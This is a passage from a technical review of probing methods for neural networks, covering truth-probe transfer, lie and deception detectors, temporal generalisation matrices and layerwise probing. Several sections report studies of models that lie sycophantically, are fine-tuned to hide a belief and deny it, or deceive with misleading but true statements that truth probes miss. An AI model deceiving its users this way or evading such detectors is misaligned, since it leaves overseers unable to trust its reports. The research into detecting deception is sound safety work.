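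The formula shows when transfer fails. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(g + q), so a mean-difference probe trained on them points along g + q. True and false negated statements differ by 2(g − q). The probe therefore separates the negated statements in proportion to

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

Suppose the difference between a network's activations for true and false statements has two parts. One part, g, is the same for affirmative and negated statements, and the other, q, reverses sign under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two. It transfers to negated statements at least partly if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and labels true negated statements false and false ones true if q is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g.

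The accuracies below 50% on negated facts fit the case in which q is longer. The balance between the two directions also seems to vary across a network's layers. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts are almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means they almost always rank false statements above true ones, but they transfer well in the middle layers. Whether probes appear to transfer to negated facts can therefore depend on which layers are tested.

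Bürger and colleagues built a probe from g and a correction for negation, using layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model. On topics left out of training, the probe was 93.9% accurate and ordinary logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. They then gave the model role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites from a buyer. On the model's own replies, their probe was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression 79%, a gap that did not appear on the held-out topics. The researchers sorted 208 replies by hand and calculated the role-playing accuracies from only the 104 that were unambiguously truthful or false, so accuracy on all the replies could be lower.

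### Other kinds of truth and other kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement: those true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four.

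Probes trained on the five types of truth failed to transfer to two kinds of lying, scoring an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In sycophantic lying, the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other kind, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies. Because the labels are reversed, a probe for literal truth would score close to 0 on the role-playing data, while a probe for meeting the user's expectations would score close to 1. The actual score of 0.55 is far from both. A probe trained on the role-playing data scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

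Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets. It did about as well on each as the best individual probe, and they concluded that the model has a general truth direction that the separate probes had missed. But a probe can also do well on all the datasets without a shared code. If it is trained on two codes at right angles, it can point halfway between them, as in the earlier calculation. If each code were clear enough for 99.9% accuracy, that probe would still reach 98.3% on both. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. A stricter test would leave each kind of lying out of the joint training in turn and test the probe on it.

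They also report that a measure of similarity between probes predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights predicts it less well (R² = 0.56). The measure weights the cosine by the covariance of the test data, which makes it equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. One of the two probes is nearly perfect on the test data because it was trained on the same kind of data. Any probe whose scores closely track that probe's scores must also do well, so the close fit does little to explain why some codes transfer.

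How well a probe transfers between the same two conditions can depend on the version of the model. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8B model, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues propose that assistant training moved the code for sycophantic lying away from the other codes.

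The 8B model also provides some evidence about whether these directions are used. Adding directions specific to one domain increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The direction that classified the most kinds of truth was therefore not the most effective at raising this preference, although the effects were small and the test contained only factual questions.

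Probes trained in another condition can also outperform probes trained in the test condition. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on 70% of its questions. The in-domain score should serve as a ceiling for transfer, but here it was evidently limited by the data used to train the in-domain probes.

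Using any of these truth probes to detect deception relies on deceptive statements being false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which leaves a truth probe no falsehood to detect.

Detectors trained on lies themselves have had a different problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared prompted lies with lies that a model learned in training. For the prompted lies, they combined 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying with trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief. One model assumes that the user is female and uses feminine endings in French translations, but denies knowing the user's gender when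 asked. The evidence that this denial is a lie is that the model's written reasoning mentions the belief.

On prompted lies, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so chance is 0.5. On trained lies, the two older detectors fell to about 0.5. A newer probe, trained on conversations in which someone asks the model whether it lied, reached 0.65. A language model that read the tested models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

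Cooney and colleagues also corrected the main result for one of the older probes. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The released code set the threshold incorrectly, and the corrected figure is 73.2%.

How well probes detect deception depends heavily on how they are trained. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, though the choice was made after seeing the results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise treats its comparison of eight earlier linear probes mainly as a comparison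 of their training data. It reports that a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on text in chat format.

### A cue that both conditions share

Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie without instructing them to. A detector that had learned to recognise an instruction to lie would succeed on every prompted lie, whatever the topic, and fail on the trained ones. If the detector were trained and tested only on prompted lies, the instruction would be a *shared confound*, a cue that accompanies the label in both the training and the test conditions.

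*Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on a small Qwen model, using honest and lying replies covering 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if the probe were detecting the prompt's wording.

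A short calculation shows that a shared cue can completely hide the difference between two codes. Suppose the activations encode whether a reply is true along one direction and a cue along a perpendicular direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. In training, the cue always matches the label. Each class mean lies a distance a from the midpoint along the truth direction and b along the cue direction. A mean-difference probe has accuracy Φ(√(a² + b²)) when the cue still matches the label at test, and Φ((a² − b²)/√(a² + b²)) when the cue is reversed. The second expression has the same form as the result for negation. The table uses three codes for which √(a² + b²) = 3.

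| What separates the classes in training | Cue matches label | Cue unrelated to label | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth only | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| truth and cue equally | 99.9% | 75% | 50% |
| cue only | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

Testing more topics in which the cue matches the label would only add more columns like the first. The middle row also shows that a probe can fail under a reversed cue even when the activations contain information about truth. That probe would be 98% accurate if it were retrained on data in which the cue varied independently of truth.

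*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to separate the cue, a prompt telling the model to deceive, from the behaviour without building a new dataset. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" in its data may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite the prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for examples with verified deception and 0.999 for the others in a 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in a 27-billion-parameter model. The probe was evidently detecting the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model then deceived.

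### What a format control did to a perfect score

Another possible control is to remove a suspected cue from the activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied this control to probes for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, each representing one type: deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

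Each type came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark rather than the type. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, then subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% (chance was 33.3%), and they concluded that format accounted for all of the separation between types.

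The control would have produced the fall to chance even if the activations contained a genuine linear code for reasoning. Because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label, the regression subtracts almost exactly the mean activation for each type. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that when all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant one. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but left this for later work.

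Their other controls are inconclusive. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy remained almost perfect, so the number of options cannot explain all of the separation, but vocabulary and subject matter still could. They also tried to steer the model from one type of reasoning to another, and the chosen directions worked no better than random ones (p = 0.286). That test included at most 15 problems, too few to rule out a modest effect. The study shows that this design cannot distinguish reasoning from format, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

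### Choosing conditions to hold out

Testing a probe on a held-out condition can rule out its reliance on a cue only if the relation between the cue and the label changes in that condition. Researchers therefore have to name the cue before choosing the condition, and they can first measure how well the cue predicts the label by itself. For probes that compare two sets of items, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a control with randomised labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. If that classifier performs as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it detects anything beyond those differences.

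The next step is to find examples in which the cue and the label come apart.

| Suspected cue | Test condition that separates it from the label |
|---|---|
| words from one topic | statements about another topic |
| probability of the text | negated statements, where truth and probability have a negative correlation |
| an instruction to lie | honest replies given despite the instruction, or lies learned in training |
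| the template that produces lies | lies produced with a different template |
| what the user expects | role-play in which the user expects false statements |

Reversing a cue's relationship to the label is more informative than removing that relationship, because reversal pushes the accuracy of a probe that depends on the cue below chance, which noise alone cannot do. As in any transfer test, the researcher also needs the score of a probe trained in the new condition.

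No finite set of conditions can rule out every alternative explanation for a probe's success, because some other property always matches the label in those conditions and differs from it elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark, for example, used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Adding common misconceptions would separate truth from popular belief, but a probe could still be detecting whether a statement agrees with textbooks.

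Deception data are also hard to obtain. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie probes on three further settings to find out whether they detect lying in general, but only one of its four models, Llama, has data for all three. A more basic obstacle, according to Cooney and colleagues, is that researchers can label a reply as a lie only after establishing that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect.

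## Training a decoder at one moment and testing it at others

Researchers can also vary when they record a network's activity. A recurrent network, for example, processes a sentence one word at a time and updates the same units after each word, so researchers can train a decoder on those units after the second word and test it after the fifth. In a transformer, they can train and test at different token positions or steps in a chain of reasoning. If the decoder still works at the later moment, the pattern it learned is present there too, but this doesn't show how the information got there or whether the network uses it.

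### The temporal generalisation matrix

King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, described the method for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. The researcher divides the recording into trials that start from the same event, such as the appearance of an image. For each time t, the researcher trains a separate decoder to predict the variable from the activity at that time alone, then tests it at every time t′. With 100 time points, this gives 10,000 scores, which form the temporal generalisation matrix. Each row is a training time and each column is a test time.

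The diagonal contains the scores of decoders tested at the same time point they were trained on, so it shows when the variable can be decoded. The other cells show whether the pattern from one time recurs at another. Test trials must be kept out of the training data for every cell, including those off the diagonal, because neighbouring moments in the same trial share much of their noise.

King and Dehaene give the example of the brain's response to an unexpected sound. Participants heard four identical sounds, then a fifth that was either the same or different. Decoders could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, but each decoder worked only close to the time it was trained on. The matrix showed a series of distinct patterns in a response that neuroscientists had treated as a single event. The later response to a rare melody gave a square pattern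 in the matrix, meaning that a decoder trained at any time during it worked at all the others.

### Seven simulated patterns

King and Dehaene simulated seven ways in which activity might develop and computed the matrix for each.

| Pattern | Simulated activity | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| isolated | three sources are active at three separate times | three separate patches on the diagonal |
| sustained | one source stays active | a square above chance |
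| chain | different sources are active one after another | a narrow band along the diagonal |
| reactivated | an earlier source becomes active again | extra patches away from the diagonal |
| oscillating | the activity reverses its sign | patches below chance |
| ramping | the activity slowly grows | a slightly asymmetric square |
| jittered | the onset varies from trial to trial | a pattern blurred in both directions |

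The sustained, chain and reactivated patterns have the same diagonal. A small example with three moments shows why. Suppose that at each moment the class means are two standard deviations of the noise apart, so a decoder trained and tested at the same moment always has an AUROC of 0.92. The decoder trained at moment 1 then gives these scores:

| Activity | Tested at moment 1 | Tested at moment 2 | Tested at moment 3 |
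|---|---|---|---|
| one pattern throughout | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| a new, perpendicular pattern each time | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the first pattern returns at moment 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| the first pattern is reversed at moment 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Training a new decoder at each moment would give 0.92 throughout in all four cases. The curve would show that the variable stayed decodable, but not whether its code stayed the same. For this reason, *From Thought to Action* (2025) used the full matrix to study how the brain produces language. It found a diagonal band for letters, which indicates that their code changed over time.

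Differences in decoding scores along the diagonal are also hard to interpret, because a dip halfway through a trial could mean weaker information or noisier activity. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) warn in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* that researchers can compare scores only when the noise is equal.

Jitter, or variation in an event's timing across trials, makes a changing code look more stable than it is. If the same event happens at step 3 in some trials and step 5 in others, a decoder trained at step 4 learns a blend of several patterns and works over a wider range of steps. The same problem arises in language models because texts differ in length and wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the third position from the end of a prompt holds different kinds of token in different model families, because their chat formats differ. Researchers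 therefore need to align positions by their role in the text, such as the last word of the question.

The matrix can also compare two conditions, with decoders trained at each time in one and tested at each time in the other. If the same process runs later in the second condition, good transfer appears away from the diagonal, and a test at equal times could miss it entirely. King and Dehaene mention an extreme case in rats. Place cells, which are neurons that fire at particular locations, repeat the sequence from an earlier run 20 times faster during sleep.

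### Reversals and asymmetries

King and Dehaene recommend AUROC over accuracy for this test. If the overall level of activity drifts after the training time, accuracy can fall while AUROC stays high, as with the shifted midpoint in the earlier calculation.

Scores in the matrix can also fall well below chance. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which a decoder learned the position of an image from brain activity just after the image appeared. Its predictions were below chance just after the image disappeared, as if the same pattern had returned with its sign reversed. They list the cause of such reversals as an open question. A second explanation is easier to test in artificial networks. The network may still use the same code but now represent a different item from the one in the researcher's labels, which the decoder reads correctly.

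Differences in signal strength alone can also make the matrix asymmetric. In the ramping simulation, decoders trained on the strong signal did better on the weak one than decoders trained on the weak signal did on the strong one. King and Dehaene say only that training on the stronger signal can be more efficient. With unlimited training data, the mean-difference decoder has the opposite asymmetry, because only the test moment matters, as in the earlier example of doubled noise. If the class means are two standard deviations apart at the strong moment and one at the weak moment, along the same direction, training on the weak signal and testing on the strong one gives an AUROC of 0.92, and the reverse gives 0.76. With 100 measurements per trial and 50 training trials per class, these AUROCs fall to about 0.74 and 0.69. The order reverses only if halving the signal more than halves the decoder's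 alignment with the true direction, which could happen if the decoder keeps only measurements that pass a significance threshold.

Frisby, Halai and colleagues (2026), in *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation*, use a stricter test, counting the code as changed only when the decoders for two moments each work at their own moment and fail at the other. Requiring both failures guards against mistaking a badly trained decoder for a changed code. They recorded from electrodes on the temporal lobes of 18 patients who were naming drawings, decoded whether each drawing showed an animal, and found that the code changed quickly. In earlier work on the same part of the brain, decoders had transferred over longer periods as the trial went on, and a recurrent network model of word meaning had behaved similarly.

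### When part of the code is stable

Many matrices are neither clean squares nor narrow bands. The scores off the diagonal are above chance but below the diagonal, and a simple model shows how little this decides. Let the difference between the class means at time t be

d(t) = a u + b v(t).

The unit vector u is the same at all times. Each time t also has its own unit vector v(t), which is perpendicular to u and to the vectors for all other times. The stable part of the difference therefore has size a, and the time-specific part has size b.

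A mean-difference decoder trained at time t has weights proportional to d(t). At its own time, the classes differ in score by d(t)·d(t) = a² + b². At another time t′, the cross terms vanish and only d(t)·d(t′) = a² remains. If the noise is equal in all directions, its effect on the score is the same at both times. The separation off the diagonal is therefore a fraction

a² / (a² + b²)

of the separation on it. Equal parts give one half. The table converts this fraction into accuracy for a moderate signal and a strong one.

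| Fraction of the separation that transfers | Accuracy if the diagonal is 84% | Accuracy if the diagonal is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 | 84% | 99.9% |

If a code is half stable and half specific to its moment, and the signal is moderate, accuracy falls from 84% to 69% when the decoder is tested at another moment. Researchers could call the same activity stable because the decoder transfers, or changing because accuracy drops. With a strong signal, accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 93%, so a code that is half specific to its moment can look almost stable.

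With only two moments, a mixed code with equal parts is identical to a code that turns by 60 degrees. Testing more moments can distinguish a mixed code from one that turns gradually, because a decoder transfers equally well to near and distant moments if the code is mixed, but less well to more distant moments if the code turns. The researcher can also train one decoder on many moments and test it at a moment left out of training. The time-specific parts largely average out, so the decoder points close to u and measures the stable part more directly. With equal parts, its accuracy at the new moment approaches 76%.

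In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) decoded features of speech sounds, such as voicing, from the brain activity of 21 people listening to stories. Decoders trained on the first sound of each word transferred partly to sounds in other positions. On a normalised scale of explained variance, their performance peaked at 71% for first sounds and at 23% to 37% for the others. Gwilliams and colleagues conclude that the brain has a code common to all positions. They leave open whether the gap in performance comes from an additional code for each position or from other differences between first sounds and later ones.

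The same recordings suggest why a changing code might be useful. Each sound lasted 78 milliseconds on average but remained decodable for about 300, so the brain was processing several sounds at once. A given decoder worked for only about 80 milliseconds. The pattern for each sound had therefore changed by the time the next sound arrived, which could keep the patterns for neighbouring sounds distinct. The amount of change also indicated how long ago the sound had begun. These effects are small, since typical decoding accuracy was only 51% to 52%.

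Activity can also change a great deal while the code for a variable stays fixed. Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained recurrent networks of 256 units to respond at the right time and place. The activity changed steadily over time, but mostly in directions at right angles to those that encoded location, and it followed roughly parallel paths for different locations. A location decoder trained at one moment in such a network can therefore work well at others, even though the activity is never the same at any two moments.

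### How a recurrent language model keeps track of number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied the temporal generalisation matrix to a language model to find out where and when it keeps the number of the subject (singular or plural). In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" although "cars" is closer. A noun like "cars", which comes between subject and verb and has the opposite number to the subject, is called an attractor.

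The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with two layers of 650 units. Each unit has a memory cell c and an output h, called the hidden activation, which change with each word:

c(t) = f(t) c(t − 1) + i(t) c̃(t), and h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t)).

Here c̃ is the new content that the unit could add to its memory. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old memory the unit keeps, how much of the new content it adds and how much it outputs.

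To test agreement, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the singular and plural forms of the verb. The test set had 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by randomly replacing the other words with words of the same grammatical type. The correct form had the higher probability in 78.1% of the ordinary sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one decoder for each of the five quantities in each layer, using activity from all the words of 1,000 other sentences. They tested the decoders separately on sentences where the model chose the right verb and on sentences where it chose the wrong one.

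| Quantity | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden activation h | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| memory cell c | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| forget gate f | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| input gate i | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| output gate o | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

They then computed the matrix for the memory cells of the second layer. Every sentence had the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the model chose the right verb, decoders from steps 1 to 5 transferred well to one another, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The decoder from step 4 worked best across the sentence. Decoders transferred poorly to and from the subject and the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the model has at least two codes for number, a short-lived one around the subject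 and a lasting one for the words that follow.

The poor transfer at the two ends has another possible explanation. At steps 0 and 6, the model has just read a word that itself shows the number, such as "boy" or "greets". A decoder trained there can rely on traces of that word's form, which are absent at the steps between. The model could therefore hold the lasting code at every step, with an additional signal at the two ends that makes the decoder rely less on the lasting code. The matrix does not rule out this mixed code.

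When the model chose the wrong verb, accuracy on the diagonal was lower from the first two steps, before the attractor appeared, so the errors seem to begin partly with a poor encoding of the subject. After the attractor, which always has the opposite number from the subject, accuracy at steps 4 and 5 fell below chance. The model's state therefore still contains information about number, since reversing the decoder's answers would put accuracy above chance. Giulianelli and colleagues take the drop to mean that this information is gone, but more likely the state now carries the attractor's number.

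Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found strong evidence for this in the same model. They identified two units in the second layer that keep the subject's number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. They trained a decoder at the subject on all the network's other units and tested it at later words in sentences with an attractor. The decoder worked for several words, but its AUROC fell to about zero at the attractor. Decoders trained on either of the two units remained accurate throughout. Most of the network's number code kept its form while its content switched from the subject to the most recent noun, although the matrix alone might have suggested that the code itself had reversed.

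Giulianelli and colleagues also made a matrix of quantities instead of times. At step 4, they trained a decoder on each of the ten quantities and tested it on the other nine, which is possible because each quantity is a list of 650 values. Grammatical number was most decodable from the second layer's memory cells and hidden activations, and decoders transferred well between the two, which shows that they share a code. The network didn't have to learn to share it, because the design of an LSTM largely guarantees this transfer. A unit's hidden activation is the tanh of its memory cell multiplied by a positive gate, so the two always have the same sign.

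### What an intervention adds to the matrix

Neither matrix shows that the model uses the grammatical number its decoders recover. In the two-unit network from the first section, if unit h2 held its value over time, a decoder trained on it at one moment would work at every other, yet the output would still not depend on h2. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore changed the model's activity and checked the effect on the verb it predicted.

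They stopped the model just after it had read the subject and applied decoders to the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers. They compared each prediction with the true number of the sentence, computed how the error depended on the activations, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced it. For a logistic decoder with weights w that gives the plural a probability p, the step is

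change = η (y − p) w,

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and the researchers set η to 0.5. If the decoder is already confident and correct, y − p is close to zero and almost nothing changes. The largest changes go to the sentences whose number the decoder gets wrong. The model then read the rest of the sentence without further interference.

| Test sentences | Right verb without intervention | Right verb with intervention |
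|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

Before the edit, the model slightly preferred the incorrect "suggest" in the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". After the edit, it preferred "suggests", mainly because the score of "suggest" fell. The probabilities of other words hardly changed. Decoders at later steps also became more accurate, including those for the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

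These results support two conclusions that the matrix could not. The pattern the decoders found at the subject affects what the model computes later, and it affects the verb in the direction its supposed content predicts.

The rise from 78.1% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences is only three more correct verbs out of 41 (35 instead of 32). The nonsense sentences are better evidence, with 279 correct out of 369 instead of 261, though they share the same 41 structures. The experiment also pushed the activity only towards the correct grammatical number. If the network uses this information, pushing towards the wrong number should produce wrong verbs, and an equally large push in a random direction should have little effect. Those two controls would have made the case for use much stronger.

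### Token positions and reasoning steps in transformers

No published study seems to have computed the full matrix for a transformer's token positions or reasoning steps yet. Recent studies have computed the diagonal, a single row, or the performance of one decoder for all moments.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of written words. The researchers gave it arithmetic problems with an intermediate result, trained a separate probe at each of the six positions, and found that the result was highly decodable at all of them. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also trains a new classifier at each step. Decoding accuracy measured this way could look the same whether the result is stored unchanged, rewritten in a new form at each step, or absent for a time and then present again. Testing the first position's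 probe at the other five would help distinguish these possibilities and would require no new recordings.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It studies a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining all its words over many steps. At the final step, one probe shared by all steps identified parts of speech with 60.2% accuracy, against 58.6% for probes trained on single steps. For the exact word, the accuracies were 15.5% and 14.6%. In the model of a mixed code, a decoder trained on T moments together keeps a fraction √((a² + b²/T) / (a² + b²)) of the diagonal separation. If the code had no stable part, a decoder trained on 16 steps would keep only a quarter. The shared probe's success suggests a large stable part, but the probe also had more training data than the others, which could hide some loss.

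*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) shows that the activity changes from step to step. On written solutions to school mathematics problems, linear probes could identify which step an activation came from, and they transferred between three versions of a model with over 90% accuracy. However, as in Bi and Zhou's networks, the activity could carry a signal for the step number while the code for everything else stays fixed.

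Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, computed what amounts to one row of the matrix. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, using the activations of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as it processed the answers with no preceding conversation. They then tested the probe on questions appended after each turn of longer conversations. Their measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all questions.

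A simple version of the probe reversed its answers after a few turns in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model answered accordingly. The researchers added such prompts to the training data and obtained a probe that no longer reversed on them, but it still reversed on some questions in other conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe's margin was negative for questions about chakras but had hardly changed for general science questions. When a script had the model argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides.

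The title attributes these reversals to a change in the representation. But much of the code seems to have stayed in place, because the same probe at the same moment still classified the general questions correctly. The model's own answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. As with the attractor in the LSTM, the probe may still be decoding the same kind of information, such as which answer fits the model's current role, while the researcher's labels refer to something else. The probe fails as a lie detector whether or not the representation changed.

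Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model and found that the same change could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They caution that they steered at different token positions from the ones they probed, so the result does not test whether the model uses the directions the probe found.

### Storage, repeated input or an unused trace

A square pattern of high accuracy in the matrix can suggest that the network is holding information in memory, and the two units studied by Lakretz and colleagues do this. At a singular subject, the singular unit stores the subject's number in its memory cell. Its input gate then stays nearly closed and its forget gate stays close to 1, so later nouns do not overwrite the number. The network needs this stable code, since fixing the plural unit at zero reduced accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor from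 92% to 48%, roughly chance.

A code can also last because the input keeps supplying the same information. In Giulianelli and colleagues' sentences, the verb at the end marks number again, so a decoder could succeed there even if the model no longer represented the subject. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the brain, where information about a word lasts longer than information about its sounds. Each word consists of several sounds in a row, so information about the word might appear to last only because its sounds keep arriving.

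In transformers, attention also lets a later token copy information directly from an earlier one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected a change into the activations of one stretch of text and measured its effect at later positions. Blocking all attention to that stretch after layer 6 removed the effect completely, so the later positions had not kept an independent copy. The same control could show whether a stable code at successive tokens comes from a single source that they all attend to.

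Finally, the network may never use the information that remains. For example, a unit might keep 90% of its value at each step and have no effect on the output. If its means for the two classes start four noise standard deviations apart, they are still 1.4 standard deviations apart after ten steps, and the original decoder has an AUROC of 0.84. Such traces do not require training. In the introspection study, the injected change also reached later positions in networks with random weights.

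In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared the task information that lasts through a prompt with the information that affects the output. They gave Gemma models several worked examples of a task, such as finding the opposite of a word, followed by a new question. Linear decoders could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from the activations of tokens throughout the prompt. They then copied the activation of a single token into a prompt without examples. Copying the activation of the colon just before the answer often restored the model's ability to do the task, but copying those of most other formatting tokens did not. Li and colleagues call the lasting task information "inert". However, because they changed only one token at a time, they could have missed information that affects the answer only when several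 tokens carry it together. They did find signs of such distributed codes in more complicated tasks.

The moment of the intervention also matters. In an LSTM, a change made at the subject can reach the verb only through the states in between, whereas in a transformer the last token can attend to the subject directly. So changing the subject's activations in a transformer may alter the verb even if the model doesn't use the information about number at the tokens in between. To test whether it does, researchers have to change that information at those tokens.

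## What probing layer by layer shows

Researchers can also keep the input and token position fixed and vary the layer. They train a separate probe on each layer and plot accuracy against depth, which gives a curve called the depth profile. Two recent studies compared depth profiles with the results of interventions at the same layers and found that they often disagreed. The layer where probe accuracy peaks may therefore not be where the network computes or uses the variable.

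### Comparing probes at different depths

In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously from the first layers to the last. Alain and Bengio point out that the training objective directly pushes only the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

The probes along such a curve rarely have the same number of weights. A block of layers in ResNet-50 outputs at least 100,000 numbers, arranged in channels that each map one feature across the image. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image and gave the probe one number per channel. Deeper blocks have more channels, so their probes have more weights and could do better for that reason alone. We can check for this effect using the errors for individual blocks.

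| Blocks | Channels | Error at the first of these blocks | Error at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error falls within every row, where the number of channels is constant, so larger probes cannot explain the whole trend. They may explain part of it, such as the ten-point drop between blocks 13 and 14. For another image network, Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. Some layers had about 4,000 features and others more than 400,000, so the probes received very different shares of their layers. The researchers found no way to make the comparison fair.

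### Why accuracy rises when information cannot

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used information theory to work out what a perfect probe would measure. The mutual information between a label T and an activation vector R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. A probe's average loss in bits (its cross-entropy) is never below H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, which is the reasoning behind the advice to use complex probes.

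BERT, a language model from 2018, almost certainly gives every sentence its own set of vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. If so, by the data processing inequality, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Using the same framework, Pimentel and colleagues infer that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT.

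Each layer is a deterministic function of the one before, so the curve would stay flat or fall if the probes were perfect and had access to whole layers. A rising curve, like the one for ResNet-50, shows only that the information became easier to extract.

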